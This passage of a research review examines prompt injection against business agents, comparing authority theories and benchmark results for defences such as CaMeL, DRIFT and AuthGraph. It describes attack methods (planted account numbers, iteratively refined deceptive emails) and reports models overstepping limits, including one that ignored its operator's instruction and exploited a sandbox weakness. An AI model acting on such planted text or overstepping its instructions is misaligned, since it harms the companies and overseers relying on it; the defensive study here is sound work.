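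The second agent may be able to prove that the summary came from the first agent, but not who supplied the account number. The summary could read the same if the number had come from an anonymous web form. The first agent might add that the email was authentic, but like a record in an ARC chain, this only reports a check that the second agent can't repeat. Summarizing also changes the text far more than adding a mailing list footer does, and it leaves no record of what was omitted. Memory notes and the shortened conversations that agents use to save space carry the same risk.

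The standards that connect agents don't solve this by themselves. Otsuka and colleagues examined the Model Context Protocol, the standard used in that ticket demonstration, and found that identity is outside its scope by design. It supports a separate standard for authorising access, but permission to read a ticket system doesn't reveal who wrote a comment in it. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, which connects agents to each other, uses signatures to protect integrity and leaves identity decisions to other protocols. Otsuka and colleagues also found no deployed standard for verifying authority that passes through several agents in turn. Companies can quite reliably identify which running program sent a message, but a trusted program can pass on a false account number.

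The role labels that OpenAI and Anthropic document are too coarse to fill this gap, because a single tool result can contain an employee's decision, a supplier's claim and a stranger's comment under one label. Microsoft reportedly offers options to exclude outside messages from some Copilot answers, which suggests that its software can use information about a message's origin before the model reads it.

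Developers could put more of this information in the prompt, but planted content could also include a line saying that an email passed DMARC. It is safer for ordinary software to store the results outside the prompt and link each important value to the original email, document version or comment. A payment program could then look up the source of an account number without relying on the agent's description of it. Identifying the source would not establish whether it has the authority to set the account number.

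### Evidence by channel

| Channel | Evidence available | What it proves | What it does not prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | SPF pass | The domain in the return address permits this server to send its email | That the From line is true, or which person wrote the message |
| Email | Valid DKIM signature | The signed content has not changed since the named domain signed it | That the signer is the author, or that the content is true |
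| Email | DMARC pass | The owner of the domain in the From line authorised its use | That the domain is the real supplier's, or that the account holder wrote the message |
| Forwarded email | Valid ARC chain | Which systems sealed the message, and what results they reported | That those systems are honest, or what they changed |
| Email thread | Quoted earlier messages | Only that the latest message contains this text | That the supposed authors ever wrote it |
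| Shared document | Owner and editor list | Which accounts control the file or can edit it now | Who wrote a particular sentence |
| Shared document | Revision history kept by the platform | Which account made a change, and when | Who was using the account, or where pasted text came from |
| Document file | Valid digital signature | The holder of the key signed this version | That the signer wrote all of it, or that it is true |
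| Ticket | Public form entry | Somebody submitted this text at this time | That the name or address belongs to the sender |
| Ticket | Entry created from an email | The support desk received an email with this sender's address | That the address was genuine, unless the ticket keeps the email's results |
| Ticket | Author label on a comment | Which account or connected tool posted it | Who first wrote the words |
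| Summary or agent message | Authenticated identity of the sending agent | Which agent or program sent it | Where its facts came from, or what it left out |

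## Theories of which source may decide what

Suppose the invoice agent has matched the packaging supplier's invoice against the order but has not yet paid it when a new message arrives in the same email thread. The message comes from the supplier's real account, passes every authentication check, and includes the right invoice number and a request to pay into a new bank account.

The supplier may have sent this message because it changed banks, or a criminal may have sent it after taking over the supplier's mailbox, as happened to the Norfund employee. The agent should use the new account only in the first case. Researchers and AI companies have proposed four ways to decide what such a message may change: rank the sources, accept instructions only from authenticated sources, ask who has authority over the particular decision, or judge whether the request fits the norms of its setting.

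### Ranking the sources

Wallace and colleagues proposed the instruction hierarchy in 2024. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) describes it as a rule for which instructions a model should obey when they conflict. The system's designer gives each source a level of trust, and the model should follow the instruction from the more trusted source. OpenAI trains its models to rank sources from most to least trusted in the order system, developer, user, tool, and reports that this made them better at resisting commands planted in tool results.

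The advantage of this rule is that an attacker can't give an email more authority by wording it well. The application sets each message's role, so an agent that respects the roles doesn't have to judge whether a command in a tool result sounds official or urgent. In practice a model may confuse the roles, as Ye and colleagues found, but in that case the model has failed to follow the rule.

The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, sets out six levels of authority. "Root" rules, which nobody can override, are at the top, followed by system, developer and user instructions and then by guidelines, which are adjustable defaults. Tool results, attachments, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages are at the lowest level and have no authority. The model should first collect the instructions that might apply. It should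 then drop any that conflict with the wording or intent of a higher-level instruction, that a later message at the same level replaces, or that look like a mistake.

A higher source can delegate some of its authority to a lower one. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop's developer passes on a customer's written preferences and tells the model to use them only for style. The customer has asked for a particular thank-you line and for any shipping discount they request. The model should include the line but refuse free shipping, because a discount is not a matter of style. Users can also delegate implicitly. For example, someone who asks a coding agent for a new feature normally expects it to follow the project's guidance files.

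*IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes content supplied for a task from authority to govern that task. If a company tells its assistant to obey an authenticated permission checker, the checker's decisions have authority because the company delegated it. A document does not gain authority by stating that it contains an authoritative decision.

Under this rule, the agent should not obey the supplier's email as a command. But it needs an account number, and the employee didn't give one. The hierarchy settles conflicts between instructions, and the request to pay the supplier doesn't conflict with either account number. If the employer's standing instructions allow payment only to accounts in the supplier record, the email conflicts with them and the agent should stop. Without such an instruction, an agent following the 2025 Model Spec would probably ask the employee, because the Spec recommends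 seeking clarification when an instruction in a tool result might be intended but could have serious effects.

One of OpenAI's examples resembles this case. A user asks the assistant to follow the IT department's instructions on an internal wiki, but someone has tampered with the page and added instructions to turn off two-factor authentication and give outsiders administrative access. The assistant should ask before doing either. However, those instructions are suspicious, while a supplier changing its bank account is ordinary. The employee can read the same thread as the agent, so asking helps only if the employee then contacts the supplier some other way.

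OpenAI published a newer version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the rules around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version updates the chain of command and adds guidance on how the model should use conversations, memories and other context to judge what people want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to an older one in philosophy and practice, but complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

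*Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes an incident in which a model didn't follow the hierarchy, even though it was clear which instruction took priority. OpenAI had told the long-running model to post its results only to Slack. The model instead followed an instruction in a public code repository to submit them there, and found a weakness in its sandbox in the process.

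Anthropic ranks Claude's principals more loosely, calling the order "not a strict hierarchy", partly because users have some entitlements that the businesses deploying Claude can't remove. Claude may also trust a well-established programming tool more than an unreliable website, although both return tool results. An office agent needs that distinction because the supplier record and the supplier's email both reach it through tools. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* makes a related criticism, that a few fixed levels are too limiting for agents with many sources. More levels would help, but no single order can be right for every decision. For example, the finance department should defer to a warehouse manager on how many boxes arrived, but should have authority over when to pay for them.

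### Accepting instructions only from authenticated sources

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, propose asking two questions about each action: which inputs acted as instructions for it, and where did those inputs come from? They define a function for each:

- Instruction attribution, I, takes an action and everything the agent had in front of it, and returns the inputs that led to the action by acting as instructions.
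- Source attribution, L, takes an input and returns the source or sources it came from.

At any step, some sources are authenticated, such as a logged-in user or the company's own database. Web pages, outside files and logged-out users are not. An action violates source authorisation if I returns any input that L traces to an unauthenticated source.

Source authorisation is one of four conditions. The other three require the agent to keep to a permitted objective, each action to serve that objective, and information to go only where the permissions allow. The permissions also precisely define Hardy's confused deputy. If an employee asks for everyone's salary, and the agent may open the salary database but the employee may not, the agent should refuse even though the employee is properly logged in.

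Siu and colleagues illustrate source authorisation with a cooking assistant that a user has asked to order ingredients. The recipe page contains a line naming one of the user's payment methods. Using that method looks on-task, because the user wanted to order food and the order needs a payment method. They still count it as a violation, because only the user should choose how to pay. In the bank-account request, outside text likewise changes one detail of a payment that somebody wants to make.

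A ban on all outside instructions would also stop the assistant from setting the oven to the temperature in the recipe. Siu and colleagues therefore allow an unauthenticated source to direct an action that serves the user's objective. This exception causes a problem in their formal definition. Write H = 1 when an action serves the objective. A secure action must then satisfy both of these conditions:

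1. H = 1.
2. Every source behind the action is authenticated, or H = 1.

Any action that meets the first condition also meets the second, so the source check never rejects anything by itself. The formula would therefore allow the recipe page to choose the payment method, which the paper calls a violation. The paper's informal idea is better than its formula. Under that idea, outside text may fill in details that the user left to that text, but it may not select something as sensitive as a payment method.

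In the bank-account case, the strict rule would prevent the supplier's email from determining which account the agent pays, so the agent would pay the old account or wait. This defeats a criminal who has broken into the supplier's mailbox, but an honest supplier that has closed its old account gets paid late. A company could avoid the delay by treating suppliers with authenticated email as authenticated sources, but the agent would then pay the criminal too. The exception doesn't help, because paying the new account serves the objective only if the account belongs to the supplier, and the agent doesn't know whether it does.

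Siu and colleagues present their functions as ideals and accept that perfect versions may not exist. Instruction attribution looks especially hard, because a language model doesn't record which sentence led it to an action.

### Authority over the particular decision

A source can be authenticated and still lack the authority to make a decision. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a finance director who still holds a delegation that the company has since amended. The director's login is genuine, but it doesn't show what the director may approve today. Blackburn and colleagues work for ChainIT, which sells a system for checking such authority.

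Zhang and colleagues start from the decision rather than the sender. Their definition of injection depends on whether a source has authority over the decision it tries to influence, and it covers false facts as well as commands. Authority can come from a person's role, the context or the user's request, but content doesn't gain it just by being relevant to the task. In their simulated company, internal records and policies outrank anything a vendor writes, and each outside party is authoritative only about its own information.

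This rule handles the faulty kettles well. The supplier can report that a batch is faulty but can't set the retailer's refund policy. It also removes the need for one ranking of all sources. For the invoice task, a company might assign decisions like this:

| Decision | What settles it | What a message in the thread can do |
|---|---|---|
| How many boxes arrived | The warehouse's delivery record | The warehouse can correct the record, and the supplier can dispute it |
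| Price per box | The agreed order | The supplier can offer a discount or request an amendment |
| When to pay | The contract and the finance department | The supplier can ask for earlier payment |
| Where to send the remittance advice | The supplier | The supplier can change the address |
| Which account to pay | The supplier's choice, once the company has confirmed and recorded it | A message can start a check but can't change the account |

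The last row needs the extra condition because Zhang and colleagues distinguish injection from misinformation. A false claim from a source entitled to settle the matter counts as misinformation, and an agent usually needs independent evidence to detect it. For example, if a user asks only what reason a buyer gave for wanting a refund, the buyer is the right source even if the reason is a lie.

A supplier's genuine request for a new account therefore comes from the right source, but the same words from a criminal using the supplier's mailbox would be an injection. The agent can't tell which it has received. The rule establishes that the supplier has to answer, but not whether it has. The company can still use the rule to work out whom to phone. If the company also makes its confirmed supplier record decisive, the agent must not pay the new account until that record changes.

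Zhang and colleagues suggest that checks on an agent's actions should accept each important value only from a source authorised to set it. Blackburn and colleagues propose a similar rule for payments, under which an agent could pay on its own within agreed limits but would need approval from a person with independent authority for a new payee or a changed destination. Each approval would apply to one exact transaction, so changing the account number afterwards would invalidate it. Both proposals require someone to have decided in advance who may set what. Many companies have done this for bank details, but far fewer have probably done it for every question that comes up in a support ticket.

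### Fitting the norms of the setting

Contextual integrity is a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum published in 2004. It holds that a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting in which it occurs. A patient's test results may properly go to a doctor, for example, but the doctor may not pass them to the patient's employer. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, extend the theory from sharing information to taking action. They use its five parameters, which describe the bank-account request as follows:

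- Sender: whoever wrote the message, who may not be the supplier.
- Receiver: whoever receives the result of the agent's action, here the holder of the new account.
- Subject: the people or organisations whose interests are at stake, here the company and the supplier.
- Information type: a change to where money goes.
- Transmission principle: the condition that makes the change acceptable, such as confirmation by phone.

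If the norm in a finance department is to confirm new accounts by phone, an email request alone doesn't satisfy it, even when the supplier really wrote the email. The agent should therefore wait. The theory also lets people question an established norm when a new practice conflicts with it, by considering the interests of the people affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purpose of the setting. The phone call would easily pass that test because it takes a few minutes and protects both companies.

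This approach is flexible because it doesn't sort text permanently into instructions and data. In an example from *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026), the same email is plain information in one task and an implied request to share project details the company wants to keep internal in another. But the agent has to infer the norms, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiments suggest models often do this badly.

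One test used 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause. In each pair, one email claimed that the recipient's assistant already had permission to act, while the other only made a request. Two detectors from Meta, which saw the emails but not what the user had asked for, scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. Such low scores are unsurprising because nothing in an email can show whether the user really gave permission.

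An assistant built on Llama 3.3 70B then read the emails for a user who had asked only for a summary. It should not have replied to any of them, but it replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed permission and 49.8% of those that didn't. The false claim made little difference, so the main failure was that the model did more than the user had asked. SecAlign, a version of the same model trained to resist injection, did worse, replying to 88.2% and 85.1% respectively.

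Agents kept to their limits more often after they had handled some legitimate requests. In 300 scenarios, a user delegated one kind of work to an agent, and a contact then asked for something outside it. Without earlier exchanges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the improper request in 29.9% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 36.2%. After one to ten legitimate requests, the rates fell to 7.0% and 24.5%, and the models still did more than 90% of the work they were supposed to do. However, an attacker who took part in the early exchanges might teach an agent the wrong limits.

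Stating the limit helped more. In another 100 scenarios, a colleague's email asked for a permitted internal task and an unapproved message to an outsider. GPT-5.2 contacted the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that messages to outsiders needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which may infer such limits better, but adding the rule takes a company almost no effort.

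### The argument that injection may be unavoidable

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian draw a pessimistic conclusion from contextual integrity. Their formal argument has four premises:

1. Whether an action is appropriate depends on facts about the world, such as who wrote a message and what the user has approved.
2. At the moment of decision, the agent can verify some of these facts, but others reach it only as claims.
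3. For some action, there are two possible situations in which the agent has exactly the same information. The action is appropriate in one of them. In the other it is not, because an attacker has produced the same claims without contradicting anything the agent has verified.
4. The agent's choice can depend only on the information it has.

The agent must therefore act with the same probability, p, in both situations. It wrongly carries out the attack with probability p and wrongly blocks the honest request with probability 1 − p. These two error rates add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or higher. If an agent accepted 10% of such requests for a new bank account, it would accept 10% of the criminals' requests and refuse 90% of the honest ones. A more intelligent model would face the same limit, because it would still lack the information needed to tell the two situations apart.

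The proof is short and correct, but it depends on the third premise. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that they haven't shown that such a pair of situations exists in every deployment. That depends on what the agent can verify and what the attacker controls. The theorem also assumes that somebody has already settled which norm applies. They support the word "always" with an informal argument that attackers can invent an unlimited range of contexts, while each method of verification covers only some of them. They also predict that the problem will become more common as agents work more independently, which may well be right.

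The bank-account request satisfies the third premise as long as the agent has no evidence beyond the email thread, because an attacker who has hijacked the supplier's mailbox can write anything an honest supplier could.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested the idea by having one model write deceptive emails and revise them after each failure. The revised emails got an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send an unauthorised message in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unrevised emails. The assistant often mistook an email's claim about the user's approval for the approval itself. However, its standing instructions told it to act directly without asking the user, and it couldn't look up what the user had really written. The 96.7% therefore shows how badly an agent can do when it isn't allowed to check, which is the situation the theorem describes.

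People who favour system-level controls, which ordinary software enforces outside the model, can accept the theorem and still think payments are manageable. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian themselves note that a trusted verifier would let the agent tell the two situations apart, so the theorem would no longer apply to them. They also recommend a layered design in which the model reasons about context while a separate system checks claims against the facts. Zhang and colleagues, who cite their work, avoid the ambiguity by having the user name the source that settles each decision.

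A second reply is that an attacker can invent endless stories, but a payment has only a few important fields, such as the payee, the account and the amount. A payment program that accepts only confirmed accounts doesn't have to evaluate the story. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian would correctly point out that it also blocks honest suppliers until someone confirms their new accounts, but the two errors don't cost the same. If paying a criminal loses $50,000 and delaying an honest payment costs $200, paying immediately makes sense only if fewer than about one request in 250 is fraudulent.

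Third, the theorem concerns one action at a time, and the agent can do more than pay or refuse. It can hold the payment while someone phones the supplier, which is reasonable in both situations, so it doesn't need to know which one it is in.

These replies are weaker when the harm lies in something the agent writes. If an email promises a customer early delivery, for example, there is no short list of fields to check against a record, and it may be hard to identify who could confirm the promise. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument is stronger in such cases and when users delegate in vague terms, as they often do.

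### What a phone call adds to the bank-account case

The agent can't resolve its doubt with more evidence from the thread, because a criminal who controls the mailbox can confirm the request, attach a letter on headed paper and copy the supplier's writing style. A long, consistent correspondence may even make the agent more confident without giving it better evidence.

The agent should therefore hold the payment and ask an employee to make an out-of-band check by calling the supplier on a phone number that the company recorded before the request arrived. If the supplier confirms the change, the employee updates the supplier record and the agent pays the new account. If the supplier knows nothing about it, the company keeps its money and the supplier learns that someone is using its mailbox. The check can still fail if the number on file is wrong, for instance because someone updated it last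 month in response to another email.

The agent doesn't need a phone call to confirm every change. A false request to send the remittance advice to a different address does little damage, and the company can check a disputed quantity against its delivery record. A call is worthwhile when a mistake would be expensive and hard to reverse and the company has no independent record to check.

### Ignoring legitimate corrections

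Suppose that, in the same thread, a warehouse colleague writes that ten of the fifty boxes arrived crushed and that the company should pay for only forty. An agent that disregards everything it reads after the task begins would pay for all fifty. An agent handling customer orders might likewise ignore a customer's correction and send a parcel to the old address. Both errors happen without an attack, because the agents are too quick to reject new information.

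*Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* counts this as a failure, since an instruction from a low-priority source may be consistent with what the user wants. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of a travel refund request that mentions the department head's approval. If a defence cuts the agent off from all outside content, the agent will ignore the approval even when it is real.

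The four rules apply differently to the colleague's email about the crushed boxes. In a strict ranking, the email has no more authority than a stranger's, although a sensible agent would still use it as information about the delivery. If the agent accepts only authenticated sources, the outcome depends on whether the company counts its warehouse staff among them. The rule based on authority over the decision gives the clearest answer, because the warehouse is entitled to report what arrived. The norms of the setting support the same conclusion, since colleagues routinely report damage this way. The agent should still confirm that the message came from the warehouse, but an underpayment is much easier to correct than a payment to a criminal.

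Training a model to resist planted commands can make it less likely to report them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave about 4,300 emails containing human-written attacks to Llama and to SecAlign, which has had such training, and asked them to summarize each email and warn about anything suspicious. Neither model did what the attackers wanted, but Llama flagged 89.8% of the attacks and SecAlign only 54.6%. This compares only two models, so it doesn't show that all such training has this effect.

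Anthropic wants Claude to be warier of an unverified message that would loosen its restrictions than of one that asks it to be more careful. By the same reasoning, an agent could accept an unverified request to hold an invoice payment more readily than a request to redirect one. Someone could abuse this to delay a payment, but the company would still have the money.

Asking an employee about every message is not a safe alternative. OpenAI warned in the 2025 Model Spec that needless confirmations could teach users to approve everything automatically. An employee who has confirmed dozens of harmless changes in a morning may approve a supplier's new bank account just as quickly, without phoning the supplier to check.

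## Tests of defences that screen content, limit tools or track origin

Researchers have tried to build software defences that settle more cases without asking an employee. Zhang and colleagues adapted seven of these defences to their own agent and tested each on the same 90 cases of task tampering. The seven include two versions of the system from *DRIFT* (2025), the system from *Progent* (2025), Weng, Feng and colleagues' system from *ARGUS* (2026), and CaMeL, which Debenedetti developed with different colleagues.

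| Defence | What it does | Attack success, all cases | Attack success, wrong actions and exact values | Tasks completed with nothing planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 17.0% | 15.5% | 95.3% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text | 15.6% | 14.1% | 98.7% |
| Sandwich | Repeats the user's request after each tool result | 10.4% | 9.9% | 98.5% |
| DRIFT's isolator | Removes suspect text | 6.6% | 6.6% | 98.0% |
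| Full DRIFT | Also checks each tool call against a plan | 7.0% | 6.8% | 88.9% |
| Progent | Limits tools and the values they accept | 15.4% | 16.5% | 74.9% |
| ARGUS | Looks for sound evidence behind each action | 9.8% | 11.6% | 78.9% |
| CaMeL | Tracks the origin of each value | 1.3% | 0.8% | 13.3% |

The fourth column covers only the 52 cases in which the harm is a wrong action or exact value, so it is the most relevant to payments. Zhang and colleagues had to rebuild the defences for their own agent, so the results may not hold for the original systems.

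### Marking or removing suspect text

Spotlighting puts markers around everything a tool returns, so that the model can tell outside text from the user's request. It helps somewhat against ordinary planted commands. In *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026), Spotlighting reduced the attack success rate against GPT-4o on AgentDojo from 40% to 23%. It made little difference to task tampering, probably because a marker only shows that the buyer's evidence came from outside, and the agent needs that evidence anyway. GLM-5 became more likely to follow false claims about what a record meant, doing so in 18.6% of runs with Spotlighting and 7.1% without.

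Repeating the user's request after each tool result worked better. In these cases the request names the record that determines the decision, so the agent probably benefits from reading that name again right after the false claim. A vaguer request might not help as much.

DRIFT's isolator uses a separate model call to remove instructions that conflict with the user's request from each tool result before the agent reads it. It removed all of the planted text 58.4% of the time with GLM-5 and 52.7% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also removed part of a legitimate result in 3.8% and 4.8% of runs, respectively, but the agent nearly always recovered the missing text. Of the defences in the table that kept task completion above 90%, the isolator had the lowest attack success rate.

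The filter fully removed between 78% and 85% of plain demands, but only 26% to 34% of false claims about the current state or the meaning of a record, which are the kind of planted text that matters most for payments. The false claims it missed were about as persuasive as they had been without a defence. A company that relies on such a filter should therefore expect the remaining attacks to look like ordinary business data.

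Zhang and colleagues also tried the simpler measure of telling the agent, in its standing instructions, which sources to trust when they conflict. For example, platform records outrank what buyers and sellers claim. Attack success fell to 8.9%, and to 2.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the agents completed 99.3% of tasks. The researchers warn that these instructions state the same principles they used to decide the right answers, so the results may overstate the benefit elsewhere. That objection is weaker for a company that has already decided which source to trust on which question, since it only has to write its rules down, though it would still meet conflicts that nobody had foreseen.

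Another approach keeps outside text away from the main agent. *AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which separate worker agents read the tool results and return only the requested values in a fixed format. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate was 0.78%, and the agent completed 64.36% of tasks, slightly more than the 63.54% an undefended agent completed. A long planted command can't easily pass through a field meant for an account number, but a false account number can because it has the right format.

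### Why tool limits miss a wrong amount

With Progent, a language model reads the user's request and writes a policy listing the tools the agent may call and the values each tool may accept. Ordinary software then checks every call against the policy. After a tool returns a result, a model can update the policy if it decides that the task needs different limits.

These limits work well when planted content asks for something unrelated to the job. In Wang, Li and Tian's test with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Progent cut attack success from 40% to 2%, while task completion fell from 79% to 76%. On the task-tampering cases, however, attack success was 15.4% with Progent and 17.0% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

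In the refund dispute, for example, the same permitted call accepts both the buyer's figure of $1,074.99 and the correct $899.99. The model writes the policy before it reads the order record, so it can't set the limits to the correct amount. If it updates the limits later, it may already have read the buyer's false claim.

Zhang and colleagues counted how often defences blocked GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from making a call that would carry out the attack. Progent blocked 8 of 116 such calls, and full DRIFT blocked 3 of 57. All 11 blocks came from limits on values. The lists of permitted tools and planned steps blocked none of the calls, because the attacks used tools that the task required.

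A company can avoid part of this problem by writing some limits itself. Progent accepts fixed rules that apply to every task, so a developer could in principle cap each refund at the amount in the order record or allow payments only to accounts in the supplier record. Such a rule works even if the attacker misleads the agent, but someone has to know in advance which record to take the value from.

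Automatically written limits also blocked a lot of legitimate work. In the simulated company office, task completion fell from 92.1% to 43.6%. Attack success also fell, from 14.8% to 6.4%, but probably partly because some agents never got far enough to make the mistake. On AgentDyn, where the agent discovers more of its task as it works, Wang, Li and Tian found that a GPT-4o agent using Progent completed 7% of tasks, compared with 53% for an undefended agent.

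### One payment through an origin-tracking system

An origin-tracking system follows each value from where it entered. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe FIDES, one such system they built at Microsoft. Their example requires a message's recipient, but not its text, to come from a trusted source, and the same rule can protect a payment.

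Suppose an employee asks the agent to pay the packaging supplier's latest invoice. The company's supplier record contains the old account number, and an emailed PDF contains a new one.

1. **The system attaches labels.** It marks the employee's request and the supplier record as trusted (T), and the email and its PDF as untrusted (U).
2. **It hides the untrusted text.** The planning model, which chooses the next step, sees only a name that stands for the PDF, such as "invoice 1". It can pass that name to another tool without reading the contents.
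3. **An isolated model reads the PDF.** This model cannot call tools. It extracts the account number, and the number inherits the label U.
4. **The label spreads.** A value made from several inputs takes the least trusted label among them. If the system combines the new account number with the supplier's trusted name, the resulting payment details are still untrusted.
5. **The system checks the payment.** The company's policy requires a trusted recipient account. The account number has the label U, so ordinary software refuses the call.

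Costa and colleagues write the fourth step with a join, ⊔, which gives the label of a combined value: T ⊔ T = T and T ⊔ U = U. This label doesn't depend on how convincing the email was. If the agent instead takes the account number from the supplier record, the label is T and the payment passes this check.

The amount is harder, because it normally comes from the invoice too. A rule that required every payment detail to come from a trusted source would block almost every invoice. The company could have the system calculate the amount from the agreed price and the warehouse's delivery record, or accept the supplier's figure up to the value of the order. Both options need good internal records, and a company without them would have to loosen the rule or ask a person.

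FIDES can allow an exception when outside text has very little room to influence the result. For example, the isolated model might be limited to answering yes or no when asked whether the email mentions a new account. The answer could still be wrong, but it can't contain an account number, so a policy might safely allow the answer to put a payment on hold.

Costa and colleagues also describe a label that lists everyone who could have written a value. When two values are combined, the new label includes everyone on either list. Unlike a single "trusted" label, this could support rules that differ by decision. For example, a system could accept a count of delivered boxes only if nobody outside the warehouse could have written it.

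Labels show where a value came from but not whether it is true, so the system would still pay a criminal whose account number was already in the trusted supplier record.

### The cost of origin tracking

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Some attacks succeeded when Costa and colleagues turned the policy checks off, so hiding the text was not enough. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1 reasoning model. These results show that hiding text selectively helps an agent complete more tasks under strict checks, but they don't compare FIDES with an agent that has no checks. Zhang and colleagues did not include FIDES in their comparison.

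They did include CaMeL, which separates planning from reading more strictly. As Tallam and Miller explain in *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a privileged model receives the user's request and writes the plan, while a quarantined model handles untrusted content. Each value carries a record of its origin and permitted uses, and software checks that record before every tool call.

Few attacks succeed in tests of CaMeL, but the share of tasks it completes varies widely. Tallam and Miller report that it completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks, a figure they attribute to CaMeL's developers, although their reference list gives the wrong paper. Wang, Li and Tian measured 53% with GPT-4o, compared with 79% for the undefended agent. In *AttriGuard*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that task completion dropped by about 20% and token use was roughly five times the usual level. On the task-tampering cases,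 CaMeL completed 13.3% of tasks, compared with 95.3% without a defence.

Zhang and colleagues don't explain this last result, but the tasks are probably a large part of the reason. In many AgentDojo tasks, the steps are mostly clear from the request, whereas an agent handling a dispute has to read the evidence before it knows whether to approve a refund. A plan written before then must cover every possible outcome. CaMeL also completed none of the AgentDyn tasks in Wang, Li and Tian's tests, and they likewise suspect that its strict rules don't suit open-ended work.

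The policies may also have contributed. Zhang and colleagues wrote their own for CaMeL and required important values, such as recipients and amounts, to come from trusted fields. Different policies or labels might let more legitimate work through. Completion also varied by model, from 6.7% with DeepSeek V3.1 to 21.1% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 13.3% is therefore a poor estimate of how well CaMeL would handle routine payments with a known sequence of steps.

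CaMeL's 1.3% attack success rate should also be read with caution, because an agent that rarely finishes a dispute has few chances to pay the wrong refund. A rough correction is to divide the number of successful attacks by the number of tasks completed under attack. This gives about 7 successful attacks per 100 completed tasks for DRIFT's isolator, 9 for CaMeL, 14 for ARGUS, 20 for the undefended agents and 24 for Progent. These are ratios, not probabilities, because a run can count as both a completed task and a successful attack. They still suggest that much of CaMeL's advantage on this benchmark came from tasks it didn't complete.

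### Checking the reason for an action

ARGUS is based on the premise that agents often need outside text to decide what to do, so it tries to check whether good evidence supports the decision. It records what the agent reads and which earlier step led the agent to read it. A small model divides each document into passages and marks each passage as benign or anomalous, partly by checking whether it is supported by material that ARGUS already treats as benign.

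When the agent proposes an action that would change something, ARGUS traces each value in it back to these passages. If a value depends on an anomalous passage, ARGUS checks whether the benign passages alone would support the same value. It also compares the action with three limits taken from the user's request. If either check fails, ARGUS blocks the action and hints at what the agent could do next, such as verifying the payee and trying again.

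Weng and colleagues tested ARGUS with GPT-4o-mini on their own benchmark, in which 40 tasks each face eight kinds of attack. ARGUS reduced the attack success rate from 28.8% to 3.8%, but it also reduced the task completion rate without an attack from 92.5% to 87.5%. The people who built the attacks then rewrote them with full knowledge of how ARGUS worked, and 5.9% succeeded. This result is encouraging, although each rewritten attack had only one final attempt.

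During attacks, the agent completed 34.1% of tasks with ARGUS and 38.4% without it, so blocking the attacker often left the user's job unfinished.

ARGUS also did worse on Zhang and colleagues' cases, where 9.8% of attacks succeeded. The likely weak point is its first judgement about each passage. When Weng and colleagues removed that step in their own test, attack success rose to 25.0%. A buyer's statement that the authorised total is $1,074.99 looks like normal evidence in a refund dispute. If ARGUS marks the statement as benign, the later checks may accept the amount.

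Wang, Li and Tian's AuthGraph sets which sources are acceptable before the agent reads anything. A planning model receives only the user's request and the list of tools, so planted content can't influence it. It produces a plan of the expected steps and which tool may supply each important value. In their example, a user wants to book a flight and a hotel, and a hotel listing contains a false flight code. The plan allows flight codes only from the flight search, so AuthGraph detects the false one without working out what the attacker wanted.

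With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, AuthGraph reduced attack success from 40% to 1% and task completion from 79% to 76%. On AgentDyn, attack success fell from 39% to 2% and completion from 53% to 51%. Completion fell only slightly, partly because the planner can extend the plan when a task depends on what the agent finds, using only tools from a list chosen beforehand.

AuthGraph comes close to enforcing the rule that each value should come only from a source entitled to set it, but the planner has to choose the right source. An employee who writes "pay the latest invoice" hasn't said where the account number should come from. The planner might choose the supplier record, which would stop the criminal, or it might reasonably choose the invoice, which would not. Wang, Li and Tian also acknowledge that AuthGraph can't detect false data inside the approved source, and they exclude tasks in which the user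 tells the agent to do whatever an email says. Zhang and colleagues did not test AuthGraph, but it might do well on their cases because each request names the source that settles the decision.

AttriGuard tests what caused a tool call before the call runs. It repeats the step with altered versions of the outside content, weakening anything that could act as a command while trying to keep the useful information. If the agent still proposes much the same call, the user's request probably caused it. If the call disappears or changes substantially, AttriGuard treats it as the result of planted content.

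Across four models and two benchmarks, He and colleagues found that no fixed attack succeeded against AttriGuard. The defence reduced task completion by about 3% and roughly doubled token use. They then gave attackers full knowledge of the defence and many chances to refine the attack text. On Gemini 2.5, 6.6% of these attacks succeeded against AttriGuard, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% against other defences that had done well against the fixed attacks. Good results against old attacks had also been misleading in CAISI's hijacking test.

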